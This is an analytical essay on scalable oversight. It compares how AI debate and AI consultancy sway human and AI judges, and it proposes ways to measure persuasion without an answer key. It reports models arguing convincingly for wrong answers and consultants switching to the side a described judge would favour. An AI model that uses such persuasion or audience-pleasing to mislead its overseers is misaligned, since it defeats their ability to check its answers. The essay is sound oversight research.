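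Both rates also matter outside experiments because, as Zhang and colleagues note, an ordinary user usually reviews a single model's answer. Suppose a model argues for the right answer 90% of the time, and users respond as these judges did. They would be right in 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% ≈ 79% of cases, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer, and they would still accept 63% of the model's wrong answers. This calculation assumes that a model choosing its own side is about as convincing as one with an assigned side, which may not be true. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found something similar when the model chose its own answer. Consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the model whether its answer was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues propose limiting the consultant's influence by letting the user accept an answer only if it passes specific checks, each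 with a known maximum chance of passing a false claim.

### Methods with no advocate to follow

The 0.46 for consultancy has no counterpart to measure in debate when two copies of one model speak simultaneously. Swapping the sides of two identical debaters changes only their names, so the judge reads the same kind of transcript either way, and the effect is zero however good or bad the verdicts are. The same is true of unaided judgment, which has no advocate, and of a neutral briefing, where everybody reads the same text.

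A neutral briefing with a serious mistake could mislead every reader and still have an advocate effect of zero. A large advocate effect therefore counts against consultancy, but it isn't evidence for debate, which might produce more errors or fewer.

An experiment by Carro and colleagues (2026) shows how the two can differ. They instructed an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, and then to judge specific claims that depended on that belief.

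| Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| With a true general belief | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| With a false general belief | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

After consultancy, accuracy in both rows moved towards 50%, the level expected if a judge always sides with a consultant chosen by coin toss. After debate, both rows moved slightly further towards the belief the researchers had planted. The misinformed judge therefore got worse even though the debates had no single advocate to follow. The changes after debate are small, however, and the instructions may have confused the model, since they told it to answer from the planted perspective and also to revise that perspective if the arguments were good enough.

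A small effect in consultancy isn't reassuring either. Residents who had made up their minds years ago would vote the same way after hearing either consultant, and so would residents who recognized every bad argument. In Michael and colleagues' results, human judges sided with a GPT-4 consultant 74% of the time when it was right and 13% when it was wrong. If the assignments split evenly, the advocate effect was −0.13, meaning that judges voted against their consultant more often than with it. (The bound still holds for the absolute value of the effect.) Their error was 20%. With human consultants, the effect was about +0.28 and the error was 26%.

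Debate does have an advocate effect when the debaters differ. If one is more skilled and they swap sides evenly, the effect is twice the stronger debater's win rate, minus one. A debater who wins 60% of its debates gives an effect of 0.20, so at least 10% of the verdicts must be wrong. An experimenter could therefore pair a strong debater with a weak one and compare the result with consultancy. Speaking order allows the same test. If judges favour whoever speaks last, and a coin flip decides the order, the error rate is at least half the resulting gap.

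### Measuring the advantage of honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure of exactly what the advocate effect leaves out, which is how much better an advocate does when its answer is true. They call it the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. The two come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to one. In their example, the judge gives 0.8 to an honest agent's answer and 0.6 to a dishonest agent's, so the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The COVID-19 judges' 84% and 63%, treated as probabilities, give almost the same difference. If the difference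 is zero, an agent whose only goal is to be believed does equally well by lying or telling the truth, and if it is negative, the agent does better by lying.

A judge can look accurate just by agreeing with a model that is usually right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was right on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. In the extreme case, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call OpenTrust, the AI picks its answer and the judge always believes it. The agent score difference for OpenTrust is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the judge would believe a false answer as readily as a true one. If a coin flip assigned the sides, its advocate effect would be 1, the maximum.

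They tested the measure on 100 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, with plausible wrong answers written by an AI model. The advocates were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some of which had a calculator, and the judge was the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Besides debate, consultancy and unaided judgment, they tested a condition called Propaganda, in which the judge reads a single argument and can't ask questions.

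These results use squared errors in place of the logarithms, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. The printed version simplifies to 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)). This can be converted to the judge's average credence in the right answer when the sides are evenly assigned, which is ½ + ½(*p*(true) − *p*(false)). The last column below is calculated from this second formula.

| Method | Agent score difference | Average credence in the right answer |
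|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 81% |
| Unaided judgment | 1.24 | 81% |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate beats consultancy by a huge margin and unaided judgment by three to five points. The translation also suggests that the squared-error version is less of a departure than it looks, because it ranks methods exactly as average credence does when a coin toss decides which answer the agent argues. It detects OpenTrust because it makes the agent argue both answers, which random assignment already did.

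The most surprising result is that consultancy left the judge much worse off than if it had heard nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the judge was easier to manipulate because it could question a consultant, which it couldn't do with a propagandist. But they also told the consultants, and not the propagandists, that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Either difference could explain the gap between the two, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

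They also tested how the advantage of telling the truth changes as agents become more persuasive. In debate the advantage grew, while the four versions of consultancy showed no consistent trend. The experiment used only five agents and one judge, so the researchers call it a demonstration of their benchmark.

None of this applies to the city charge. To compute the agent score difference, an experimenter has to know which answer is true, so that one agent can be told to argue for it and another to argue for the false one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to answers with quality ratings instead of true or false labels, but someone would have to supply the ratings. They also warn that a method might do well on such tests only because the questions have checkable answers.

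### Moral dilemmas without a key

In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues used the AI model's own opinion in place of an answer key. One of the dilemmas they collected was whether a scientist should stay on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash served as debaters and consultants on the 145 questions where their stances were stable, sometimes arguing for their own stance and sometimes against it. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

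The researchers counted wins, computed Elo ratings (the system used to rank chess players), and measured how often the judge gave the same verdict when different advocates argued the same question. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own stance, and consultants also won more often when they did so. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but they take lying to mean arguing for something one doesn't believe.

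I'd want to rule out another explanation first, a reader might reasonably object: the judge may simply have shared the debaters' opinions.

  

Language models learn from similar text and tend to agree on many moral questions. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already leaned towards the stance that the debaters held, that stance would win regardless of who believed it. Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare arguments without knowing which ones the debaters believed, and it rated those against a model's own stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. So the stances that won more often had the weaker arguments by GPT-5's ratings, as one would expect if the judge had a prior leaning. Without an answer key, nobody can say whether the judge's verdicts or GPT-5's ratings came closer to a good answer.

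The study also bears on open consultancy. Before the consultancies and some of the debates, the researchers described a judge whose character clashed with the model's stance, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side that this judge would presumably like. They rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. A consultant who is free to choose may therefore choose what the listener wants to hear, and a user who then agrees with it has learned very little. (The real judge had no such character, so the advocates were aiming their arguments at someone who wasn't there.)

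The judge's consistency gives a rough limit on the advocate effect. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its more common verdict on a question in 77.7% of consultancies, 85.9% of debates in which the models spoke in turn, and 84.5% of debates in which they spoke simultaneously. Each question had eight consultancies, apparently four for each side, so the advocate effect can be at most twice the less common verdict's 22.3% share, or about 0.45. It could be far smaller, because verdicts can vary for reasons other than the consultant's side. Anyone could calculate the effect itself from the researchers' published data.

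Verdicts were more consistent after debates than after consultancies, and the real difference may be larger than these figures suggest. Consultancy had only eight verdicts per question, and chance alone produces a larger majority with eight verdicts than with 12 or 24, so consultancy looks more consistent than it is. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge who ignored the arguments could reach the same verdict every time.

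The debaters were different models, so the verdict could follow the advocate rather than the answer. When the models spoke simultaneously, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% to 20% and GPT-4o 69% to 31%. Those win rates seem to leave out ties, the questions on which neither model came out ahead after swapping sides. Most results were ties. Six pairings on 145 questions could have produced 870 decisive results, but they produced 185. So the verdict usually stayed with the same answer when the stronger model changed sides. When the models took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker by more than chance would explain in five of the six pairings.

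Carro and colleagues infer from the stable verdicts that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but one side of a dilemma might have better arguments, in which case a judge with no prior opinion would be equally stable. The study had no human judges, no neutral briefing and no record of the judge's unaided verdicts. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for its view on each of the 145 questions before it read any arguments would have shown how many of its later verdicts were opinions it already held.

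## What does a change from the unaided verdict show?

An experimenter can get the unaided verdict in two ways, and the choice affects what the movement away from it can show.

### Asking other judges, or asking the same judges first

The experimenter can give the question alone to a separate group, as Kenton and colleagues did in their direct question-answering condition, so that nobody in the debate group has to commit to an answer before the debate begins. But even randomly assigned groups may differ by chance from the start. With 90 residents in each group and opinion evenly split, the groups would differ by at least 10 percentage points roughly one time in five.

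The alternative is to ask the same judges before and after they receive help, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments. Each time, the judge picked one of two statements, for example about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The experimenter can then compare each judge's two verdicts and see who switched.

A weakness of this design is that the first answer may affect the second. A resident who has just voted against the city charge may read the debate looking for reasons to have been right, or may not want to appear fickle. Either would make the debate look less influential than it is. The bias could also run the other way if being asked twice makes people think the experimenter expects them to change their minds. All of Carro and colleagues' human participants answered before the debate, so their data can't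 show how large these effects are. A simple check, which needs no answer key, would be to ask only half of the debate group beforehand and compare the two halves' final verdicts.

A judge may also change verdict simply by guessing. One who picks at random between two answers each time will switch half the time, even with nothing to read in between. To measure how much of the switching is guesswork, an experimenter needs a group that answers twice without hearing any arguments.

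Carro and colleagues also changed the second question. Some participants read the debate about 1970s policy and then said whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 had been on a commercial flight or a test flight. They couldn't repeat their first answer, although they may still have felt committed to the general belief behind it. But the researchers didn't record what participants thought about the crash before the debate, so they couldn't count how many changed their minds.

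Verdicts with and without a debate are easier to compare when the judge is an AI. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of an earlier answer, so an experimenter can put the same question to the same model both ways. But the baseline still depends on the prompt. In one pairing in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the prompt told the judge to treat a solver's defence of its own work as biased and to trace through an example before deciding. Removing these and similar instructions raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.75 when it saw only the proposed solution, but left it at 0.85 when it also saw a critic's opening statement. The critic's measured benefit therefore fell from 18.5 points to about 10.

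### Net and gross movement

Suppose the same residents vote on the city charge before and after a debate. Let *u* be the share who switch from no to yes, and *d* the share who switch from yes to no. Then

net movement = *u* − *d*

gross movement = *u* + *d*.

In the invented figures, 50% of residents voted yes unaided and 60% voted yes after a debate. This net change of 10 points could mean that 10% of residents switched to yes and nobody switched to no. It could also mean that 50% switched to yes and 40% switched to no, so only 10% kept the same vote.

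Gross movement puts a limit on what the debate can have done. If each judge has one right answer (which may differ from judge to judge on a question of value), every switch between yes and no either corrects an error or introduces one. So

change in accuracy = (share switching from wrong to right) − (share switching from right to wrong),

and accuracy can't rise or fall by more than the gross movement. If a debate switches 3% of verdicts, it can't have improved accuracy by more than 3 points, and nobody needs an answer key to know that. If it switches 40%, accuracy may have risen by up to 40 points or fallen by up to 40.

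Everyone who switches is wrong exactly once, either before or after switching. The error rates before and after therefore add up to at least the share of people who switch. If 40% of residents switch, at least one of the two rates is 20% or more, but the votes don't show which.

On a single question such as the city charge, an experimenter can report net movement towards yes. Across a hundred unrelated questions, average movement towards "the first answer" means nothing, because the order of the answers is arbitrary. The experimenter can still report gross movement, but a large figure doesn't necessarily mean that judges learned a lot.

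### When debate moved judges the wrong way

The clearest warning against that reading comes from a February 2026 forum post by Elasky and Nakasako, who published *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* with Naman Goyal three months later. The debaters chose their own answers. In the version with two solvers, each wrote a solution and defended it in two rounds of speeches, and the judge could accept both solutions or reject both. The tasks included programming problems from BigCodeBench+, a cleaned-up benchmark whose solutions can be checked with automated tests, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a visual rule from examples. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge.

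To find out what the arguments added, they also ran a no-transcript condition, in which the judge saw the proposed solutions but no speeches. This is the right baseline for the speeches because everything else stays the same, but it isn't quite unaided judgment, since a stronger model's solution is already a form of help. They tested unaided judgment too, by asking the judge to solve the task alone.

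Compared with the no-transcript verdicts, double consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts and debate changed 21%. Of the verdicts that debate changed, 76% changed for the worse. Even if all the others changed for the better, the effect on accuracy was

21% × (24% − 76%) ≈ −11 points.

Double consultancy can't have changed accuracy by more than 4.6 points. A researcher without an answer key would have seen that debate changed more than four times as many verdicts as double consultancy, and might well have concluded that debate helped judges more. Elasky and Nakasako don't specify which tasks and models these figures cover.

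Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that debate makes judges too willing to accept wrong answers. On the programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, judges endorsed a wrong solution 30% of the time when they saw no speeches, 39% after double consultancy and 90% after debate. Most of the harm came from rounds in which both solutions were wrong. The judge's verdict was correct in 62% of those rounds after double consultancy and 11% after debate. They think that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right, and that the judge stays more sceptical when the two cases don't respond to each other.

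I doubt this is the whole story, a careful reader might say, and the 90% figure gives some grounds for it.

If the rate counts each solution separately, a judge who picked exactly one of two wrong solutions would reach only 50%. A rate of 90% would then mean that judges often accepted both. Elasky and Nakasako mention preliminary signs of a bias towards calling both solutions correct.

Councils often choose between two rival plans. Both may be bad, but a debate between their supporters could persuade residents that one must be worth adopting. A yes-or-no vote on the city charge avoids this mistake, because yes and no can't both be wrong for the same resident.

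In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions did at least as well as judges who also saw speeches. Debate did worse than the matching consultancy in 11 of the 16 combinations of task, model and format, about the same in four and better in one. The one better result came on the ARC-AGI puzzles, in a format where a critic responded to a single solver and the debaters used the best of four drafts of each speech. Selecting drafts raised accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. So whether debate raises or lowers judges' accuracy can depend on the quality of the speeches.

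The result also depends on the models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate beats consultancy once the weak judge is above some threshold of capability. Both judges in the February experiments were small models.

### When a large improvement leaves no net movement

The team's later experiments show the opposite danger, that an experimenter may see no change in the verdicts and miss a real improvement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured how much more often the judge accepted a proposed solution after seeing the critic's opening statement than after seeing the solution alone, separately for right and wrong solutions.

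The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming the proposer was right as often as when it solved the tasks alone.

| Debater / judge | Acceptance of right solutions (points) | Acceptance of wrong solutions (points) | Net movement towards accepting | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | −8 | +11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | 0 | +15 |
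| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24 | +17 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | +2 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | +2 | +2 |

With the Gemini models, the critic led the judge to accept more right solutions and fewer wrong ones, so the total number accepted barely changed even though accuracy rose by about 15 points. A researcher who looked only at that total would have wrongly concluded that the critic had no effect. Across the three pairings where the critic helped, the total fell in one, stayed about the same in another and rose in the third. Without the critic, Opus 4.5 rejected too many right solutions, while the other two judges accepted too many wrong ones.

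Gross movement, the share of verdicts that changed in either direction, must have been at least 15% with the Gemini models, so it would have shown that something had changed. But it could not have distinguished the Gemini improvement from the 11-point loss in the February experiments.

### Human judges in debate and consultancy

For human judges, the best evidence on how verdicts change comes from Carro and colleagues, who analysed the verdicts of 507 people in five conditions. In two of these, a single judge answered a question, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then answered the question again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in both. The counts in this table are calculated from their percentages.

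| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Change in accuracy | +16.3 points | −2.5 points |
| Gross movement | 25% | 42.5% |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Without the answer key, only the last two rows would be available, and they show that consultancy changed more minds and left judges more confident. Anyone who treated either result as a sign of learning would have preferred consultancy, even though it left judges slightly less accurate.

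Some of the switching was probably guesswork. People who guessed both times would switch in half the cases, and the consultancy judges, who started at about 51% accuracy, switched in 42.5%. No group answered twice without hearing arguments, so we can't tell how much of the switching came from guessing and how much from the consultants' influence.

### Does the experiment show that debate beat consultancy?

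The improvement after debate was statistically significant when corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028), while the change after consultancy was not (p = 1.0). A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another don't establish a difference between the two, so these results don't show that debate did better than consultancy.

When Claude Sonnet 4 judged without any planted belief in Carro and colleagues' study, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy (p = 0.041) and from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate (p = 0.068). Only the first drop is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, yet the two are nearly the same size. When the researchers compared final accuracy after the two methods directly, they found no significant difference.

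They report no such direct test for the human judges. For single human judges, they directly compare two kinds of debate, in which the judge finally answered either the original question or a related one. Final accuracy was 57.6% and 58.4% respectively. They take this as a sign that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, but the uncertainty ranges from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the comparison could have missed a substantial difference.

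We can compare debate with consultancy using the published counts, but the result depends on the measure. Debate leads by about 9 points in final accuracy, which could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.29). It leads by about 19 points in the change in each judge's accuracy (Mann–Whitney test, p ≈ 0.04, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

The gap between 9 and 19 points arises because the debate group began 10 points lower. One reason is that only 51% of the debate judges held the correct general belief about their topic, compared with 60% of the consultancy judges. Another is that, among judges with a false general belief, only 20% of the debate group got the specific question right at the start, compared with 37.5% of the consultancy group. A group that starts low has more room to improve, and if it started low partly through unlucky guesses, its accuracy will tend to rise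 when the judges are asked again.

One way to allow for this is to look separately at judges who started right and judges who started wrong:

- Of those who started wrong, 35% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41% after a consultancy.
- Of those who started right, 11% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 44% after a consultancy.

So debate did better because judges who started with the right answer rarely abandoned it. It was no better than consultancy at correcting mistaken judges. If half the judges in each group had started right and the rates of switching had stayed the same, about 62% of debate judges and 49% of consultancy judges would have finished right.

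This calculation makes it more likely that debate's advantage is real, and it fits the earlier human experiments. But it was done after the fact, on small groups. The researchers say they assigned participants to subtopics at random, but they seem to have recruited for the five conditions as separate experiments, with different average pay. The groups may have differed in ways that don't show up in their first answers.

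Without an answer key, an experimenter can't interpret a judge's decision to keep their starting answer. After a debate, 34 of the 38 judges who started with the right answer kept it, as they should under good oversight. But 35 of the 54 who started with a wrong answer also kept theirs. Without the key, the experimenter couldn't tell which of these 69 judges had resisted a bad argument and which had ignored a good one.

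### AI judges whose averages barely moved

After Carro and colleagues planted true and false beliefs in Claude Sonnet 4, its accuracy changed in opposite directions for the two kinds of belief, but these changes almost cancel out in the averages. Across both kinds, accuracy went from 52.3% to 50.8% after debate and from 51.5% to 48.0% after consultancy, and neither change was significant.

There is stronger evidence that consultancy pulled judges away from their planted beliefs than that debate pushed them further towards those beliefs. Consultancy moved the groups by 17 and 10 points, which chance is unlikely to explain, while debate moved them by only 2 and 5 points, and neither of those shifts was significant. The evidence for debate's effect is stronger when judges had to answer a related question afterwards. Accuracy then rose by 7.6 points among judges with a true belief and fell by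 9.1 points among those with a false one. Seven further runs with panels of judges moved in the same directions during the debate stage, though only four of the 14 shifts survived correction for multiple comparisons.

GPT-5.2 shows the cancellation most clearly. After a debate, its accuracy rose from 86% to 99% when it had a true belief and fell from 17% to 6% when it had a false one, so its average barely changed, from 51.5% to 52.5%. Other judges behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, improved with either belief, rising from 4% to 20% when it had a false one.

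The design may have contributed to Claude's pattern. In the single-judge debates, the prompt included a quotation of the judge's earlier answer and an instruction to take it into account, whereas the consultancy prompt didn't quote the answer. This is a direct case of the commitment problem. It probably can't explain the whole pattern, because the panel prompts didn't quote earlier answers either, and those judges still moved towards their beliefs during the debates.

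A researcher without the answer key would see different results depending on what else they knew. One who used separate groups of judges before and after the debates, and had no record of the judges' beliefs, would see GPT-5.2 split about evenly between the two statements both times and conclude that the debates had no effect. One who asked the same judges before and after would find that 15% of verdicts had switched.

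A researcher who also knew each judge's starting belief could see whether judges with opposite beliefs moved closer together. Before consultancy, the two groups of Claude judges were 81 points apart in how often they chose a given statement, and afterwards they were 54 points apart. With debate, the gap grew from 78 points to 85. Consultancy narrowed the gap without making judges more accurate on average, because consultants argued for the wrong statement half the time and judges in both groups moved towards whatever their consultant defended. A narrower gap is therefore not enough reason to prefer a method. Bayesian tests of movement are a stricter check on a change of mind than agreement is, but researchers also have to apply them without knowing who was right.

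## Can a warranted change of mind be told from persuasion without knowing the answer?

Probability theory limits how a person's credences can move if they are responding properly to evidence. These limits are the same whichever answer is right, so an experimenter can use them to detect some unwarranted changes of mind without knowing the answer.

They come from Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a credence when new evidence arrives. Suppose a resident gives a credence of *p* to the claim that the city charge would cut traffic by a tenth, and a pilot scheme is about to report. She thinks the report will be favourable 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. After a favourable report, her credence should be

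0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

If she starts at 50%, a favourable report takes her to 80% and an unfavourable one to 20%. She thinks the two reports equally likely, so the average of her possible later credences is 50%, which is where she started. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

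expected later credence = present credence.

She can still think a small rise more likely than a large fall, as long as the two balance when weighted by their probabilities. This balance is in her own expectations, so she also has to be well calibrated for an experimenter to see it across many questions. That means claims she gives 70% turn out to be true about 70% of the time.

### Drift towards the consultant

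In consultancy, the coin toss means that the consultant's side tells the judge nothing about which answer is right. A judge who knows this should also expect the consultant to present whatever helps its side and leave out the rest, and should discount the case accordingly. Some cases will be stronger than the judge expected and some weaker. Over many questions, the following average should therefore be close to zero:

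drift = average of (credence in the consultant's answer after the session − credence in it before).

A positive drift means that judges discount too little, and a negative drift means that they discount too much.

The coin toss also supports a second argument, which doesn't require the judge to be Bayesian. In a hypothetical experiment, judges' average credence in the consultant's answer rises from 50% to 62%. Because of the coin toss, that answer is right half the time, so the judges' final credences in it are 12 points too high on average. Subtracting 12 points from each would lower their mean squared error by 0.12², or 0.0144. The experimenter can be sure of this improvement, apart from sampling error, without knowing any of the right answers.

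The test doesn't need a huge sample. If the changes in credence have a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 independent sessions are enough to put a 5-point drift two standard errors from zero.

It doesn't apply to open consultancy, though, or to ordinary chatbot use. If a model chooses its own side and is right 90% of the time, its choice is evidence, and a judge whose confidence in that side rises from 50% to 90% on learning the choice has done nothing wrong.

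The rule constrains the credence in an answer fixed in advance, such as the one the coin assigned to the consultant, so it also isn't enough to ask judges how confident they are in whichever answer they picked. The resident who moves from 50% to either 80% or 20% always ends up more confident in her preferred answer, and she should. The rise in judges' confidence after Carro and colleagues' consultancies therefore doesn't by itself show that anything went wrong.

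### Why verdicts don't follow the same rule

A judge's verdicts can move a long way towards an advocate even when her credences show no drift on average. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but has to report the full result.

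Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so she thinks an incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and she convicts. She knows the other 40 defendants are innocent.

| What the judge learns | Average credence in guilt | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0% | 70% |
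| The result of the prosecutor's best investigation | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| The whole truth | 30% | 30% | 100% |

The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would by revealing everything, even though the judge reasons perfectly and knows his strategy. He can do this because she convicts once her credence in guilt reaches 50%. Raising it from 30% to 50% gets him a conviction, while lowering it from 30% to 0% loses him no convictions, since she would have acquitted anyway. The judge's verdicts are right 70% of the time with or without the investigation.

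The earlier result that at least half the advocate effect on verdicts is error still holds here. If a coin chose between this prosecutor and a defence lawyer who presented nothing, the effect would be 60 points and the error rate 30%, exactly the minimum that result allows. But the judge would make those errors because she lacked information, not because she reasoned badly.

Without further assumptions, verdicts give only a wide range for judges' average credence. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), a prosecutor knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants and wants to know how many are guilty. If the judge convicts when their credence in guilt is at least 50%, each conviction reflects a credence between 50% and 100%, and each acquittal a credence between 0% and 50%. The average credence could then be anything from 20% to 70%. The same arithmetic applies to the COVID-19 judges, who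 sided with their consultant in 73% of sessions. Their average credence in the consultant's answer could have been between about 37% and 87%, a range that includes 50%, which would mean no drift.

Experiments should therefore record probabilities as well as verdicts, and word the question carefully. A judge who picks an answer and then rates their confidence at 30 out of 100 probably doesn't mean that the other answer is 70% likely. Asking "How likely is it that the first statement is true?" before and after avoids this problem.

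### Movement should pay for itself in certainty

A debate between two copies of one model has no single advocate to drift towards, but a different consequence of the martingale property covers that case. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a person's credence moves with how much more certain the person becomes. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian,

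expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence goes from *p* to *q* in one step, then

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The left side is movement minus reduction. On the right, *p* − *q* has an expected value of zero by the martingale property, so the whole expression does too. Summing over steps extends the result to any number of steps.

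The beliefs of the resident waiting for the pilot report satisfy the equation exactly. Whether she goes from 0.5 to 0.8 or to 0.2, her movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

Suppose a judge goes from 0.5 to 0.9 after one speech and back to 0.5 after the next. The movement is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but the judge ends as uncertain as before. One such swing doesn't prove a mistake, since a strong rebuttal can bring anybody back to 0.5, but it shouldn't happen often. A Bayesian at 0.9 can expect to fall to 0.5 at most one time in five, because even if the credence rose to 1 the other four times, the average would be only 0.9. If half of all judges swing like this, many of them must have put too much weight on at least one of the speeches.

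To use the test on debates, an experimenter would ask judges for a credence after every speech. A judge who leans towards whoever spoke last might go from 50% to 70%, back to 50%, up to 70% and back to 50%. Comparing only the first and last credences would show no change, but the movement adds up to 0.16 with no gain in certainty.

Movement can also be too small. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin analyse a person who starts with the correct credence and sees one piece of evidence. If the person overreacts to the evidence or gives too little weight to the starting credence, expected movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty. If the person underreacts or gives the starting credence too much weight, expected movement is less than that reduction.

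They then applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' probability estimates moved about 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. On Betfair, a large betting market, the movement in beliefs was close to equal to the reduction in uncertainty after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a far larger gap in people's beliefs about their future wages, which moved more than five times as much as their uncertainty fell.

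Careless reporting also inflates movement, because random errors in a judge's stated credence count as movement. Augenblick and Rabin found the effect small for moderate errors. In one simulation, reports that mostly fell within a band 20 points wide raised the ratio of movement to reduction from 1 to about 1.08. They also suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. Changes of 30 points would reach that total after 34 steps, but changes of 10 points would need 300.

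*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people in experiments and in betting and financial markets react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. So if judges move too much after a consultancy and too little after a debate, the debates may have contained stronger evidence. A study that mixes weak and strong arguments could also find movement and reduction in balance because the two errors cancelled out.

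### The Martingale Score for language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply the no-drift rule to language models. They take a model's credence at one point in its reasoning and its credence later, and fit a straight line across many questions:

change in credence = *M* × (starting credence) + constant + error.

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. For a calibrated Bayesian, it should be zero apart from chance, because the starting credence shouldn't predict the change. If the score is positive, a model that starts out favouring an answer tends to favour it more as it goes on, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a credence that starts at 90% will on average shift 8 points further upwards than one that starts at 10%.

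The score, *M*, is closely related to the movement test. If starting credences average 50%, then average movement minus average reduction in uncertainty, over one step, equals −2*M* times the variance of the starting credences. A positive score therefore corresponds to too little movement.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question:

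- forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket;
- contentious opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views;
- whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

Each model both reasoned step by step (chain of thought) and debated a copy of itself, under three conditions: with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to argue only for its existing belief. Six models and three conditions give 18 scores for each combination of method and question type. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

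| Questions | Average score, chain of thought | Average score, debate | Significantly positive, chain of thought | Significantly positive, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | −0.010 | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Contentious opinions | 0.102 | 0.072 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.057 | 0.143 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

He et al. conclude from a regression on all the data that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasting results support this, but on paper acceptance the average entrenchment score is more than twice as high for debate as for chain of thought. The scores also measure entrenchment per step, and a step in a debate may not be comparable to one in a chain of thought.

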